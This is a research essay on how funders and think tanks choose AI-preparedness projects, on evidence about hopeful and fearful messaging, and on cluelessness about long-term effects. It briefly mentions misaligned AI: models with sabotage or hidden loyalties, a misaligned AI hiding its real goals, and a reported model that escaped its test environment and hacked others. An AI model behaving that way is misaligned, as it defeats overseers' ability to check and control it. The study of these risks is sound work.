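Forethought began from the forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. On current trends, the number of AI researchers that companies can run will grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and its efficiency tenfold, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. People would have to make decisions much faster, without being able to think any faster. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

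The paper uses the term "grand challenges" for developments that force people to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They include new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. A year later, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggested eight projects, roughly in order of how excited its researchers were about them:

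1. Test whether AI models have good character, and whether they behave as their developers' published rules promise.
2. Make AI good at big-picture strategy three to six months sooner than it would otherwise be.
3. Check AI models for sabotage and hidden loyalties.
4. Broker deals in which a misaligned AI admits to its real goals in return for a reward.
5. Build AI tools that help the public work out what is true.
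6. Build AI tools that help people negotiate, and check that others keep their agreements.
7. Found an institute for space governance.
8. Organise AI researchers into a coalition that would refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed red lines.

The 2025 paper shows with an example how a grand challenge leads to a first task. Suppose a developer tells an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Whether the AI refuses could decide whether a coup succeeds. A few people could write a hundred such cases in a month, try them on today's models, and compare the answers with the developers' rules.

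Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, says the organisers of its AI2050 programme imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, then ask which problems people must have solved. James Manyika, who chairs the programme with Eric Schmidt, gives ten answers in his *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, all worded as past achievements. A problem can count as solved if people are merely staying well ahead of it as AI advances. The ten include keeping increasingly powerful AI under control and answering the economist John Maynard Keynes's question of how people will live well once they no longer have to work.

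This approach resembles backcasting, but without dates or an order of events. It produces a list of topics, and researchers who receive awards work on one or more of them. It doesn't show whether progress on a topic is good. For example, the list starts with the scientific obstacles to more powerful AI, including AGI, and someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would rather leave those obstacles in place.

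Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up scientific organisations, looks for missing tools. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues explain that universities generally lack the engineering teams to build shared tools and datasets, while investors have little reason to fund tools that everyone can use. Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* links each obstacle in a field to a capability that could remove it and to the people already working on that capability. The map draws on hundreds of conversations and covers 20 fields, but Convergent Research warns that it is neither comprehensive nor a list of priorities. To fill a gap, Convergent can launch a focused research organisation, a nonprofit with a fixed lifespan and a specific technical goal. This method suits problems that a tool can solve, so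 it could have led someone to the chip-monitoring devices in Plan A but probably not to the treaty.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, commissions project plans. Its original collection, *The Launch Sequence* (2025), contains 16 projects that America needs for a future with advanced AI and that nobody will build fast enough by default. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to submit a pitch of 200 to 400 words, which must explain why the problem matters, why markets won't solve it in time, and what to build. IFP pays people with promising pitches $10,000 and helps them write a plan of up to 2,000 words over 8 to 14 weeks. It then looks for funders and for someone to lead the project.

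| | Starts from | Steps | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A forecast of very fast progress | Challenges, then actions that can't wait, then projects | Eight ranked projects with suggested first steps |
| AI2050 | An imagined success in 2050 | Expert conversations, then hard problems, then nominations | Ten problems, and awards to researchers |
| Gap Map | Obstacles that hold back science | Gap, then missing capability, then existing efforts | A database without a ranking |
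| Launch Sequence | Short pitches | Outline, expert advice, full plan | Plans that a funder or government can act on |

A small team that wants to start next month will get the most help from IFP's plans, because they include a cost and a deadline. But IFP considers only projects that someone has pitched, and it originally asked what America needs. Forethought searched more widely and found ideas few funders would think of, such as a broker for deals with AI systems. But its ranking is a matter of judgement, and Forethought says some of its own staff disagree with the ranking.

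### Tests for choosing between projects

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share solved when resources increase by a given percentage, and neglectedness is how large a percentage increase an extra dollar buys. Multiplying them gives the good done per dollar:

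(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars

For example, suppose solving problem A would do 100 units of good and solving problem B would do 1,000. People spend $10 million a year on A and $1 billion on B. In both cases, 1% more money solves 0.2% of the problem. An extra $1 million is 10% more for A, so it solves 2% of the problem and does 2 units of good. For B it is 0.1% more, so it solves 0.02% and does 0.2 units. The extra money therefore does ten times as much good when spent on A, the smaller problem.

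This formula takes the problem as given, but nobody knows which challenges AI will bring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore also favours work that would be useful in many different futures. Suppose there are five possible crises, each with a 20% chance of being the one that matters. A project that improves the outcome of every crisis by 5% is better than one that improves a single crisis by 20%, which has an expected improvement of only 4%. The general project might be as simple as changing procurement rules so that civil servants who work on sensitive matters can use the best AI models. It may even help in a crisis that nobody has foreseen. But general work can easily become vague, and its backers will find it harder to show that it changed anything.

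Some work can wait for better AI. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today can only affect the years before that happens. The paper thinks most preparation for nanotechnology can wait for the same reason. It gives several reasons why other work can't:

- **The problem comes before the help.** People could use AI to seize power before AI is good enough to help anyone stop them. If they succeed, they will control the better AI too.
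- **Early rules last.** The last major agreement on outer space has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and the paper expected new ones by around 2027.
- **Institutions are slow.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and elected leaders serve for years, even if AI can draft a treaty in an afternoon.
- **People don't yet know who will win.** A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything might happily swap it for a guaranteed 20%. Once it has won, it has no reason to share.

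A related test is whether the people who could act are losing their influence. AI companies currently depend on engineers who are hard to replace, so a threat by many of them to leave would be serious. Forethought expects these engineers to lose most of this leverage once AI can do the research by itself. AI already does a growing share of that research, so their leverage is probably shrinking now.

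### Three projects and two forecasts

Three of the listed projects show how these tests can disagree: IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), Forethought's coalition of AI researchers, and Forethought's space governance institute. *The Great Refactor* proposes using AI to translate widely used open-source software into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Attackers exploit these errors to crash systems or run their own code, and they account for around 70% of security vulnerabilities in software written in the older languages C and C++. The project aims to translate 100 million lines of code by 2030 for about $100 million.

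| Test | Great Refactor | Coalition of AI researchers | Space institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Billions of dollars in avoided attacks, perhaps much more | Could stop a company from building AI that helps with a coup | Possibly enormous, as nearly all resources are beyond Earth |
| Neglectedness | Others work on translation, but few on small volunteer-run libraries | Forethought knows of no serious effort | Industry lobbying costs only tens of millions of dollars a year |
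| Tractability | High, because engineers can test each translation | Low, because members would have to risk their jobs | Unclear |
| Useful in many futures | Yes, against criminals, hostile states and rogue AI | Only while companies need human researchers | Only if space matters early enough |
| Can it wait? | Partly, since later AI will translate more cheaply | No | Partly, but early rules may last |
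| Is leverage disappearing? | No | Yes, quickly | Perhaps, if new agreements come soon |

IFP estimates that the Great Refactor would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $4.8 million each, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. On those assumptions, a vulnerability costs $27,000 on average, or $18,900 after allowing for the 30% that are unrelated to memory. The saving reaches $2 billion only if the code contains about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per thousand lines. If there is only one per 10,000 lines, the saving falls to $200 million. If attackers also exploit only 0.05% of them, the saving falls to about $40 million, which is less than the project costs.

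The next table compares all three projects using invented numbers. "Lost by waiting" is the share of a project's benefit that the world would lose if nobody started now. The last line for each date is the value times the chance times that share, divided by the cost.

| | Great Refactor | Coalition | Space institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if it works | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Cost | $100m | $10m | $20m |
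| *AI research fully automated in 2028* | | | |
| Chance it works | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Lost by waiting | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Expected value per $10m | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| *AI research fully automated in 2036* | | | |
| Chance it works | 60% | 5% | 2% |
| Lost by waiting | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Expected value per $10m | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

If automation comes in 2028, the coalition is easily the best choice, because its members will soon lose their leverage and the Great Refactor won't be finished in time. If automation comes in 2036, the order is reversed, because the coalition could start in 2030 with little loss and the software engineers would have time to finish the Great Refactor.

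Other assumptions matter just as much. If being first in space lets one country dominate everyone else, the institute's value might be ten times higher, and it would rank first with either date. If other organisations would translate most of the code anyway, so that waiting loses only 10% of the benefit, the Great Refactor falls to 0.6 in the 2036 case and ranks last. So a funder who hasn't thought about when AI will automate research can't say which of these projects is best.

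A funder with a large enough budget could pay for all three projects. The coalition and the institute together cost less than a third as much as the Great Refactor. A former AI researcher choosing how to spend the next two years can't divide her time as easily. Her skills may matter more to her decision than the table does, since Forethought thinks someone with her background would be a good founder for the coalition.

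### Putting defence first

Bostrom proposed another way to choose between projects, called differential technological development. He argued that people should try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Buterin's defensive acceleration and Nielsen's coceleration build on a similar idea. IFP applies it to projects, and complains that too few people use AI to build things that help defenders more than attackers. It thinks AI safety researchers have focused on keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading and have done too little to prepare for the possibility that they spread anyway.

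A project's effect depends on how it changes the gap between attack and defence. For example, suppose a new kind of cyberattack will be possible in January 2029 and a defence against it in January 2031, leaving everybody exposed for two years. A project that brings the defence forward by 18 months cuts this to six months. But if attackers learn enough from the project to start attacking a year earlier, the exposure lasts 18 months, so most of the benefit is gone. If they start two years earlier, the exposure lasts two and a half years, so the project has done harm by making it longer than it would otherwise have been.

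The Great Refactor does well on this rule. Translating a library removes a whole class of errors and gives attackers no comparable benefit, although they would learn something from a public list of the weakest libraries. An AI system that finds vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers can both use it. It helps defenders more if they get it first and can install patches quickly. IFP acknowledges that much critical infrastructure runs on outdated software because its operators are afraid to change it, so the patches may come too late.

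The same difficulty affects tools unrelated to weapons. In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether AI coordination tools are more likely to help people cooperate or collude. Software that helps ten countries find a fair climate agreement could also help ten companies fix prices. Forethought has a similar worry about AI that collects public information. It wants people to use such AI to check compliance with treaties, but not to expose military weaknesses that could tempt someone to attack.

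People can also disagree about whether speeding up a technology makes the world safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that improving AI algorithms now might make the later burst of progress less sudden, because fewer improvements would be left to find. Someone who thinks safety research needs every available month would see the same work as bringing the danger closer. The rule to put defence first doesn't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about how AI progress works.

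The rule is most useful for technologies with a clear asymmetry, such as far-UVC lamps or Rust translations. For other technologies, a team can change how it releases its work. For example, it could give a vulnerability finder to software maintainers three months before anyone else and check how many had installed fixes by the end of that period.

### Rating the reliability of public figures

One idea under Forethought's fifth project is small enough to trace from its long-term aim to the first few months of work. That aim is to help society make better decisions while AI changes the world quickly. Politicians, executives and commentators often have reasons to describe the future in ways that suit them, and they currently lose little by being wrong. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a browser tool that would show a speaker's track record to anyone reading their claims.

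The software would collect a person's public statements, pick out specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, and the predictions and promises against what happened later. It would then combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, which might show that someone is reliable about chips but not about release dates. Users could look at the evidence behind each rating.

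Forethought estimates that processing about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) with a good AI model costs 1 to 10 cents. If checking a claim takes 5,000 tokens, checking 1,000 of one person's claims costs $50 to $500. That is too much for a curious reader to pay, but trivial if thousands of readers share the result.

Forethought expects tools that rate public statements to do most of their good by changing what people say, because speakers will know that others can check. This works only if enough of the right people look at the ratings. Suppose a commentator gains 10 units of attention from a bold false claim and 6 from a careful true one, and would lose 8 units if her whole audience saw a bad rating. If a quarter of them see it, the false claim still earns her 10 − 2 = 8 units, more than the true one. If half see it, both claims earn her 6. Most websites never reach half of anyone's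 audience, so the builders might do better to start with the few dozen producers and editors who decide which commentators to invite.

Forethought recommends first automating the assessment of single statements, and improving the method until careful readers find it reliable. It suggests starting with an audit of well-known pundits' predictions. In a few months, a team of three could plausibly check 50 predictions from each of 20 technology commentators and publish the source and reasoning for all 1,000 verdicts.

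Even if every verdict were correct, the ratings would still be very noisy. Someone who is right 60% of the time could score anywhere from about 46% to 74% on 50 predictions, so the team couldn't fairly rank a person who scored 60% below a colleague who scored 70%. With 500 predictions each, the same ten-point difference would be good evidence that the colleague is more accurate.

Forecasting scores also depend on the grading rules. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. Neither figure shows how good the forecasters are unless the reader knows how hard the questions were, since anyone can score 100% by predicting only things that are certain to happen. The team should therefore compare people on questions that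 several of them answered.

The team could check the software's accuracy by comparing its ratings with those of human graders who don't know its verdicts. To find out whether the ratings change behaviour, it could assess 200 commentators but publish the ratings of only 100, chosen at random, and after a year compare how many false or misleading claims each group made. If there was no difference, the most important step in the theory of change would have failed, and the team could stop or look for a more influential audience. Even if publishing the ratings did reduce such claims, the team would still be relying on argument to claim that this leads to wiser decisions about superintelligence.

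**How it could fail.** The company World Monitor (2026) published an automated scorecard of its own forecasts in July and had to disown the figures in October. An audit found that the system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored others at a different probability than the one published. Those errors embarrassed only the company, but a similar mistake about a politician could lead to a lawsuit and would give everyone with a bad rating an excuse to dismiss the whole project.

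People would also try to game the ratings. They could delete predictions that turned out wrong, or stop saying anything specific. Forethought suggests recording deletions, and rewarding people for interesting claims as well as accurate ones. It also suggests letting users choose which sources to trust when the facts are controversial. This could defeat the purpose, because a politician would have nothing to fear from supporters who all chose friendly sources.

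A project that rates people's track records can mislead the public through its choice of whom to rate, even if every rating is accurate. A commenter on the forum post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* points out that people will nominate those they disagree with, and recommends choosing more or less at random. Paying customers could also influence the project. Forethought suggests that it could earn a profit by selling assessments of companies' statements to financial firms. Those firms would probably like to see the results before the public does, and might stop paying if the ratings hurt companies whose shares they own.

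An AI model might also judge the company that built it too leniently. *Design Sketches* describes a "flip test" for this kind of bias. Testers swap the names in otherwise identical cases and see whether the model's answer changes. The rating team could run this test every week. But the people being rated might set up rival tools that rate them more favorably, and most readers won't study how any of these tools work. IFP, which also wants better tools for checking facts, is wary of giving any one group the power to decide what is true. It prefers systems like Community Notes on X, which show a correction only if readers with different political views find it helpful.

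### What became of the listed projects

IFP has the clearest record of turning its ideas into funding and legislation. In January 2026 it reported that its plan for X-Labs, independent research teams outside universities, had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill. Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science Funding* reports that the foundation called for proposals in May. Teams will be paid for reaching milestones, and a university that leads a bid must turn its lab into an independent organisation before the main phase begins. Any scientific results will therefore take longer.

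A philanthropic fund has been set up to buy the technical documents that drug companies submit to regulators, so that AI can learn from them. By January, work had begun on a bill to help automate the replication of scientific studies. IFP says several authors are still building what they proposed, including cheaper brain mapping and better detection of new pathogens. It describes progress on 9 of the 16 original projects and gives no news of the other seven, which have not necessarily failed. By September 2026, IFP had added one new plan to the collection, on delivering gene therapies to the right cells.

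The Great Refactor is still much smaller than the $100 million organisation it was planned to be. Herbie Bradley, who proposed it, received grants from IFP and others to explore founding a nonprofit. Other organisations are also working on the problem. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is paying for research on automatic translation, according to *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026). DARPA, the American military's research agency, and Microsoft were already working on it in 2025. Their work is good for security, but it weakens the case for a new organisation unless they neglect the small libraries that volunteers maintain.

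Convergent Research has launched the most organisations. It says it has raised almost $400 million since 2021 and started almost a dozen of them, an average of roughly $35 million each. At least one, EvE Bio, has produced data that outsiders can use. It measured how a large number of compounds act on the parts of the body that drugs can target. Convergent Research (2025) reported in November that the data, the largest public collection of its kind, was available through two widely used databases. Nobody has measured how many discoveries it has led to. The Gap Map can't have contributed much to any of these organisations, because it appeared only in April 2025, after Convergent had launched most of them.

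Forethought's own work on its eight projects has mostly been research. When it published the list, it was already working on AI character and running a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars. In September it published another article on space, about using superintelligent surveillance to keep order among distant probes. Forethought also tries to find specific people to pursue its ideas. The number of projects that start this way would be a better measure of success than the number of articles.

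AI2050's results are the hardest to judge. Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million over five years to the programme, which chooses researchers through closed nominations. It can count awards and papers, but its list of hard problems, which Manyika last updated in June 2023, includes no test for whether any of them has been solved. Such a test is difficult to imagine for "what it means to be human in the age of AI".

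None of these figures shows what would have happened without the lists. Some of IFP's authors already worked on their subjects and might have raised the money anyway. IFP could find out by taking a set of equally promising pitches, helping a randomly chosen half of the people who wrote them, and checking on everyone two years later. It should know how to do this, since it agreed in 2023 to design experiments on how the National Science Foundation funds research.

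## Whether hopeful visions make people act

The projects on these lists will happen only if people give up something else to work on them. An engineer has to leave her job to found an organisation, and a legislator has to spend scarce time on a bill that few voters have asked for. Advocates of positive scenarios often say that hope would motivate such people to act, while talk of doom paralyses them. Others reply that people try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that pleasant visions make them complacent.

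A message can win attention, change beliefs, build support for a policy, or lead people to put in months or years of work, and it may do one of these without the others. A headline about killer robots could attract a million readers without persuading any of them to write to a legislator. Both sides tend to lump these effects together as motivation.

### Imagining an ideal society

Some of the best evidence that hopeful visions make people act comes from Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*. In one experiment with 201 Americans, three groups wrote about their ideal society and a control group did not. Everyone then rated how much they wanted to do things like volunteer for an organisation that supports social change. The writers averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, and the control group 4.34. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, which means a random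 writer would outscore a random member of the control group roughly 60% of the time. The writers were also less satisfied with their present society, and no more inclined to escapist daydreaming.

In a follow-up with 197 people, those who described only their ideal society, or the ideal and then the present one, wanted to do more than the control groups, but those who described the present first and then imagined the ideal did not.

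These experiments asked people a few minutes later what they wanted to do, and stating an intention takes no effort. The participants also invented their own utopias, whereas readers of a positive scenario get somebody else's. Karnofsky's respondents were lukewarm about every complete utopia he showed them. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Greens or space invaders*, add that a utopia's content probably affects how well it motivates people. They compared a green utopia with a science-fiction one, which is closer to most hopeful visions of AI. Participants associated the green one with warmth and other attractive qualities.

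### Fantasies that sap energy

The main evidence for the worry that hopeful visions make people complacent comes from four small experiments with American students, reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011).

In one study, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the rest questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the group that imagined being admired and barely changed in the other. In another study, 50 students expected to enter an essay contest with a $200 prize. Those who fantasised about winning then rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined things going badly.

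In the experiment that came closest to measuring real achievement, 49 students imagined the coming week, either going perfectly or in whatever way came to mind. Forty returned a week later, and those who had imagined a perfect week reported accomplishing less (5.74 against 6.57 on a seven-point scale). However, two of the seven questions behind these scores were about how disappointed the students were and how the week compared with what they had imagined. A student who had imagined a perfect week could score lower on both even after doing as much work as the others.

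Kappes and Oettingen think a positive fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance, so they don't gather the energy to achieve it. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019) review this research in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* and conclude that indulging in such fantasies makes people feel accomplished but leads to little effort and little success.

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine what they want and then think about what stands in the way. Someone who wants the United States and China to trust each other's AI inspections would picture that world, then consider that nobody has yet built a device both sides would accept. This fits the order effect in Fernando's follow-up, although imagining the ideal alone worked about as well there. Fernando and his colleagues suggest that people who imagine an ideal society compare it with their own without being asked to.

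*Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) reports that contrasting also works with fears. But contrasting ties people's commitment to how likely they think they are to succeed, so someone who sees no chance of success may sensibly give up. A scenario with a believable route to success can raise the reader's estimate of that chance, which is a better argument for positive scenarios than their cheerfulness.

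### What dystopias do

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested whether dystopian fiction makes people less willing to take part in politics, as it should if doom paralyses them. The three experiments involved 272 adults and over 700 students. Some participants read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a brutal government, and watched scenes from the film.

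Afterwards they gave armed rebellion against an unjust government 27 out of 100 for how justified it would be, compared with 20 among people who saw nothing. Their trust in politicians did not change significantly, nor did their intention to sign petitions, volunteer or contact their representative. Jones and Paris report on the political science site Good Authority that violent scenes from a film without dystopian politics had no such effect, and that news of real protests in Thailand had little effect.

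The dystopia therefore changed what people thought was acceptable without making them apathetic or more active in ordinary politics. But *The Hunger Games* also shows somebody fighting back, and a story without that, such as one in which a superintelligence kills everyone in an afternoon, could still leave people feeling helpless. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* argues that a dystopia can guide people as a condition they try to avoid, which requires them to think they can avoid it.

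### Losses, gains and the end of civilisation

People who favour warnings often appeal to loss aversion, part of the theory of choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. If a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 feels like 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, so people turn it down even though it would earn them $25 on average.

This may not carry over to the future of civilisation. The gambler knows the odds, sees the result at once and bears it alone. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, which may be decades away and would affect everyone. People also cannot feel eight billion deaths eight billion times as strongly as one. And the gambler can avoid the loss by refusing the bet, whereas a citizen who signs a petition barely changes the risk.

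Loss aversion also depends on what people compare an outcome with. People who take the present as normal see a world without disease as a gain, but once they come to expect that world, a treaty that delays it by ten years feels like a loss. A vivid positive scenario could therefore turn its readers against caution.

Health researchers have compared the two kinds of message. A gain-framed message to smokers might be that quitting will lengthen their lives, and a loss-framed one that continuing to smoke will shorten them. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Gallagher and Updegraff found that gain-framed messages were better at encouraging preventive behavior, such as quitting smoking or exercising, but the effect was very small (a correlation of about 0.08). This is some evidence against the view that losses always motivate people more. But both messages recommend an action that smokers know how to take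 and that benefits them personally, which few messages about superintelligence can do.

### How people feel about AI

A hopeful message about AI has to overcome a good deal of suspicion. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. British polling presented in June in *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) found that only 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity.

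Some of what AI enthusiasts hope for worries other people. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) showed British adults four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. Only two of these, an easier life and a longer life, excited more people than they concerned. The idea of AI as a perfect friend excited 11% and concerned 30%. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" If mental contrasting works as Oettingen thinks, that sense of powerlessness may be a bigger obstacle to action than pessimism.

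### A climate test in 63 countries

The largest comparison of messages about a global danger, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. No single approach was best for all four outcomes measured.

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Effect compared with the control group |
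|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points out of 100 |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share information online | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Doing a tedious task to get trees planted | None | No increase, and several approaches reduced it |

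Frightening or saddening people was therefore most effective at encouraging the easiest action. It also reduced support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. The letter raised policy support at nearly every level of belief.

The approaches that reduced tree planting all took a lot of time, so participants may have had less patience left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five other approaches increased planting. Several of those told people what scientists or other citizens think or do, which is neither a hopeful vision nor a fearful one. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that the very popular method of showing people their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, while other strategies worked better.

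### Which messages work for which outcome

The evidence favours urgent and concrete warnings for getting attention. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate advertisements on 350,000 people. When asked what would motivate them, people said gentle and polite messages, but urgent instructions with pictures of climate damage did best in practice. Something similar seems to hold for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation", even after famous warnings about extinction, until news stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025.

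Attention to an issue doesn't reliably lead to support or action. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for regulating it. Support depended more on trust and perceived risk.

Making a danger feel close is the best-supported way to change beliefs, although the effect in the climate study was small. Detailed argument may do more for people willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Soares's book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend, and the study had no control group.

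The strongest evidence for hopeful visions concerns support for policy. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised climate messages on 1,654 people. Liking the future in which society acts predicted policy support nearly three times as strongly as disliking the future in which it doesn't (coefficients of 0.62 and 0.22). The experimenters randomised the letters but not these feelings, and people who already support a policy will naturally like a world where it succeeds. The letters also made the good future more attractive and the bad one less attractive, which suggests a writer can usefully describe both.

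Making a story personal can help too, but how much depends on the topic. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI about their own lives under different policies. Compared with a short written scenario, this changed attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16.

The experiments on AI risk mostly compare one fear with another. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. In March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*,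 extinction came last again, scoring 14 out of 100.

The two studies' results on job loss conflict. In the British trial, job loss was among the weakest harms, even though it is the one people most often raise unprompted. Focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people care about losing their jobs but think it is up to them to retrain. A message about job loss can therefore be compelling without giving people a reason to contact a politician.

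Campaigners can still mention extinction. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded conservative and liberal focus groups' reactions to messages as they listened. The story that worked with all the groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophe.

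*UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation of AI. But people in the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss ranked AI well below problems like war and unemployment. Campaigners therefore have more to gain from making AI a higher priority for the public than from persuading more people to support regulation.

Nobody has run a good experiment on whether hopeful visions lead to sustained work. The closest is the tree-planting task, which lasted minutes. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, but think such people are unusual. A message that does badly with the public might still be the best way to find the few hundred people who will spend years on the problem. But we don't know how many capable people the warnings drove away, or how many a hopeful scenario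 would have recruited.

Ordinary message tests can't show whether hopeful visions make people act, because the outcome is too rare. If a scenario persuades one reader in 2,000 to change career, a test with 1,000 readers has a 61% chance of finding nobody who does. For now, the most reasonable guess is that sustained work needs an attractive goal, an honest account of the obstacles, and a next step that the reader can take. Weick's small wins would then help keep people going. This guess rests mostly on Oettingen's research into personal goals and much less on evidence about politics or AI.

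### An experiment on AI messages

A better study would give each participant one of six texts of the same length: an AI catastrophe, a catastrophe with a way to prevent it, a good future, a good future with the obstacles to it and a way to reach it, an account of present harms, or something unrelated. Comparing the texts that offer a way forward with those that don't would show whether hope matters, or whether people mainly need something to do. Different writers should produce several versions of each text, so that one brilliant story doesn't decide the result.

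The researchers would record who finished reading, how likely participants thought each future was, and whether they would put AI policy ahead of something else they cared about. They would then offer every participant real work, such as checking AI models' answers for an hour a week, and count how many were still doing it after six months. The study should include engineers and civil servants as well as the general public, because the best message may differ between these groups.

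If 1% of one group and 2% of another kept working, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group, or nearly 14,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message tests, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that price, recruitment would cost about $115,000, but engineers would cost more to recruit and six months of follow-up would add to the total.

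## How far present work can steer the long-term future

Suppose a hopeful scenario persuades an engineer to spend the next ten years on AI safety. Her work improves the long-term future only if its effects last and are good on balance, and all four strategies depend on the same two conditions. But people may be unable to tell whether an action's distant effects are good or bad, and even good effects may fade within decades.

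### Cluelessness

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains how helping an old lady across the road could change who is alive in a thousand years. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, so they have a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

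The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought such effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves answers that the number of people whose identity depends on the delay grows with each generation. The good and bad effects are also very unlikely to cancel out. Similarly, someone who takes random steps forwards and backwards is, on average, about 8 steps from the start after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000.

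So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will make history better. Greaves thinks this ignorance is harmless, because people can decide by expected value. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel out in the calculation, leaving only the benefit to her.

Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is more troubling. It arises when people have specific reasons to expect good long-term effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding for health care might also make governments less likely to provide it themselves.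 These arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

The Plan A deal on AI chips has the same structure. It would gain time for safety research, but it would also let computing power accumulate, which would make a later collapse more dangerous. Suppose the deal is worth +100 if it holds and −100 if it collapses, and the evidence supports any probability from 45% to 60% that it holds. Its expected value is then between −10 and +20. Greaves suggests that in such cases it may be indeterminate which choice is right. But if further research narrowed the range to 52–58%, the expected value would be between +4 and +16, and the deal would be worth signing.

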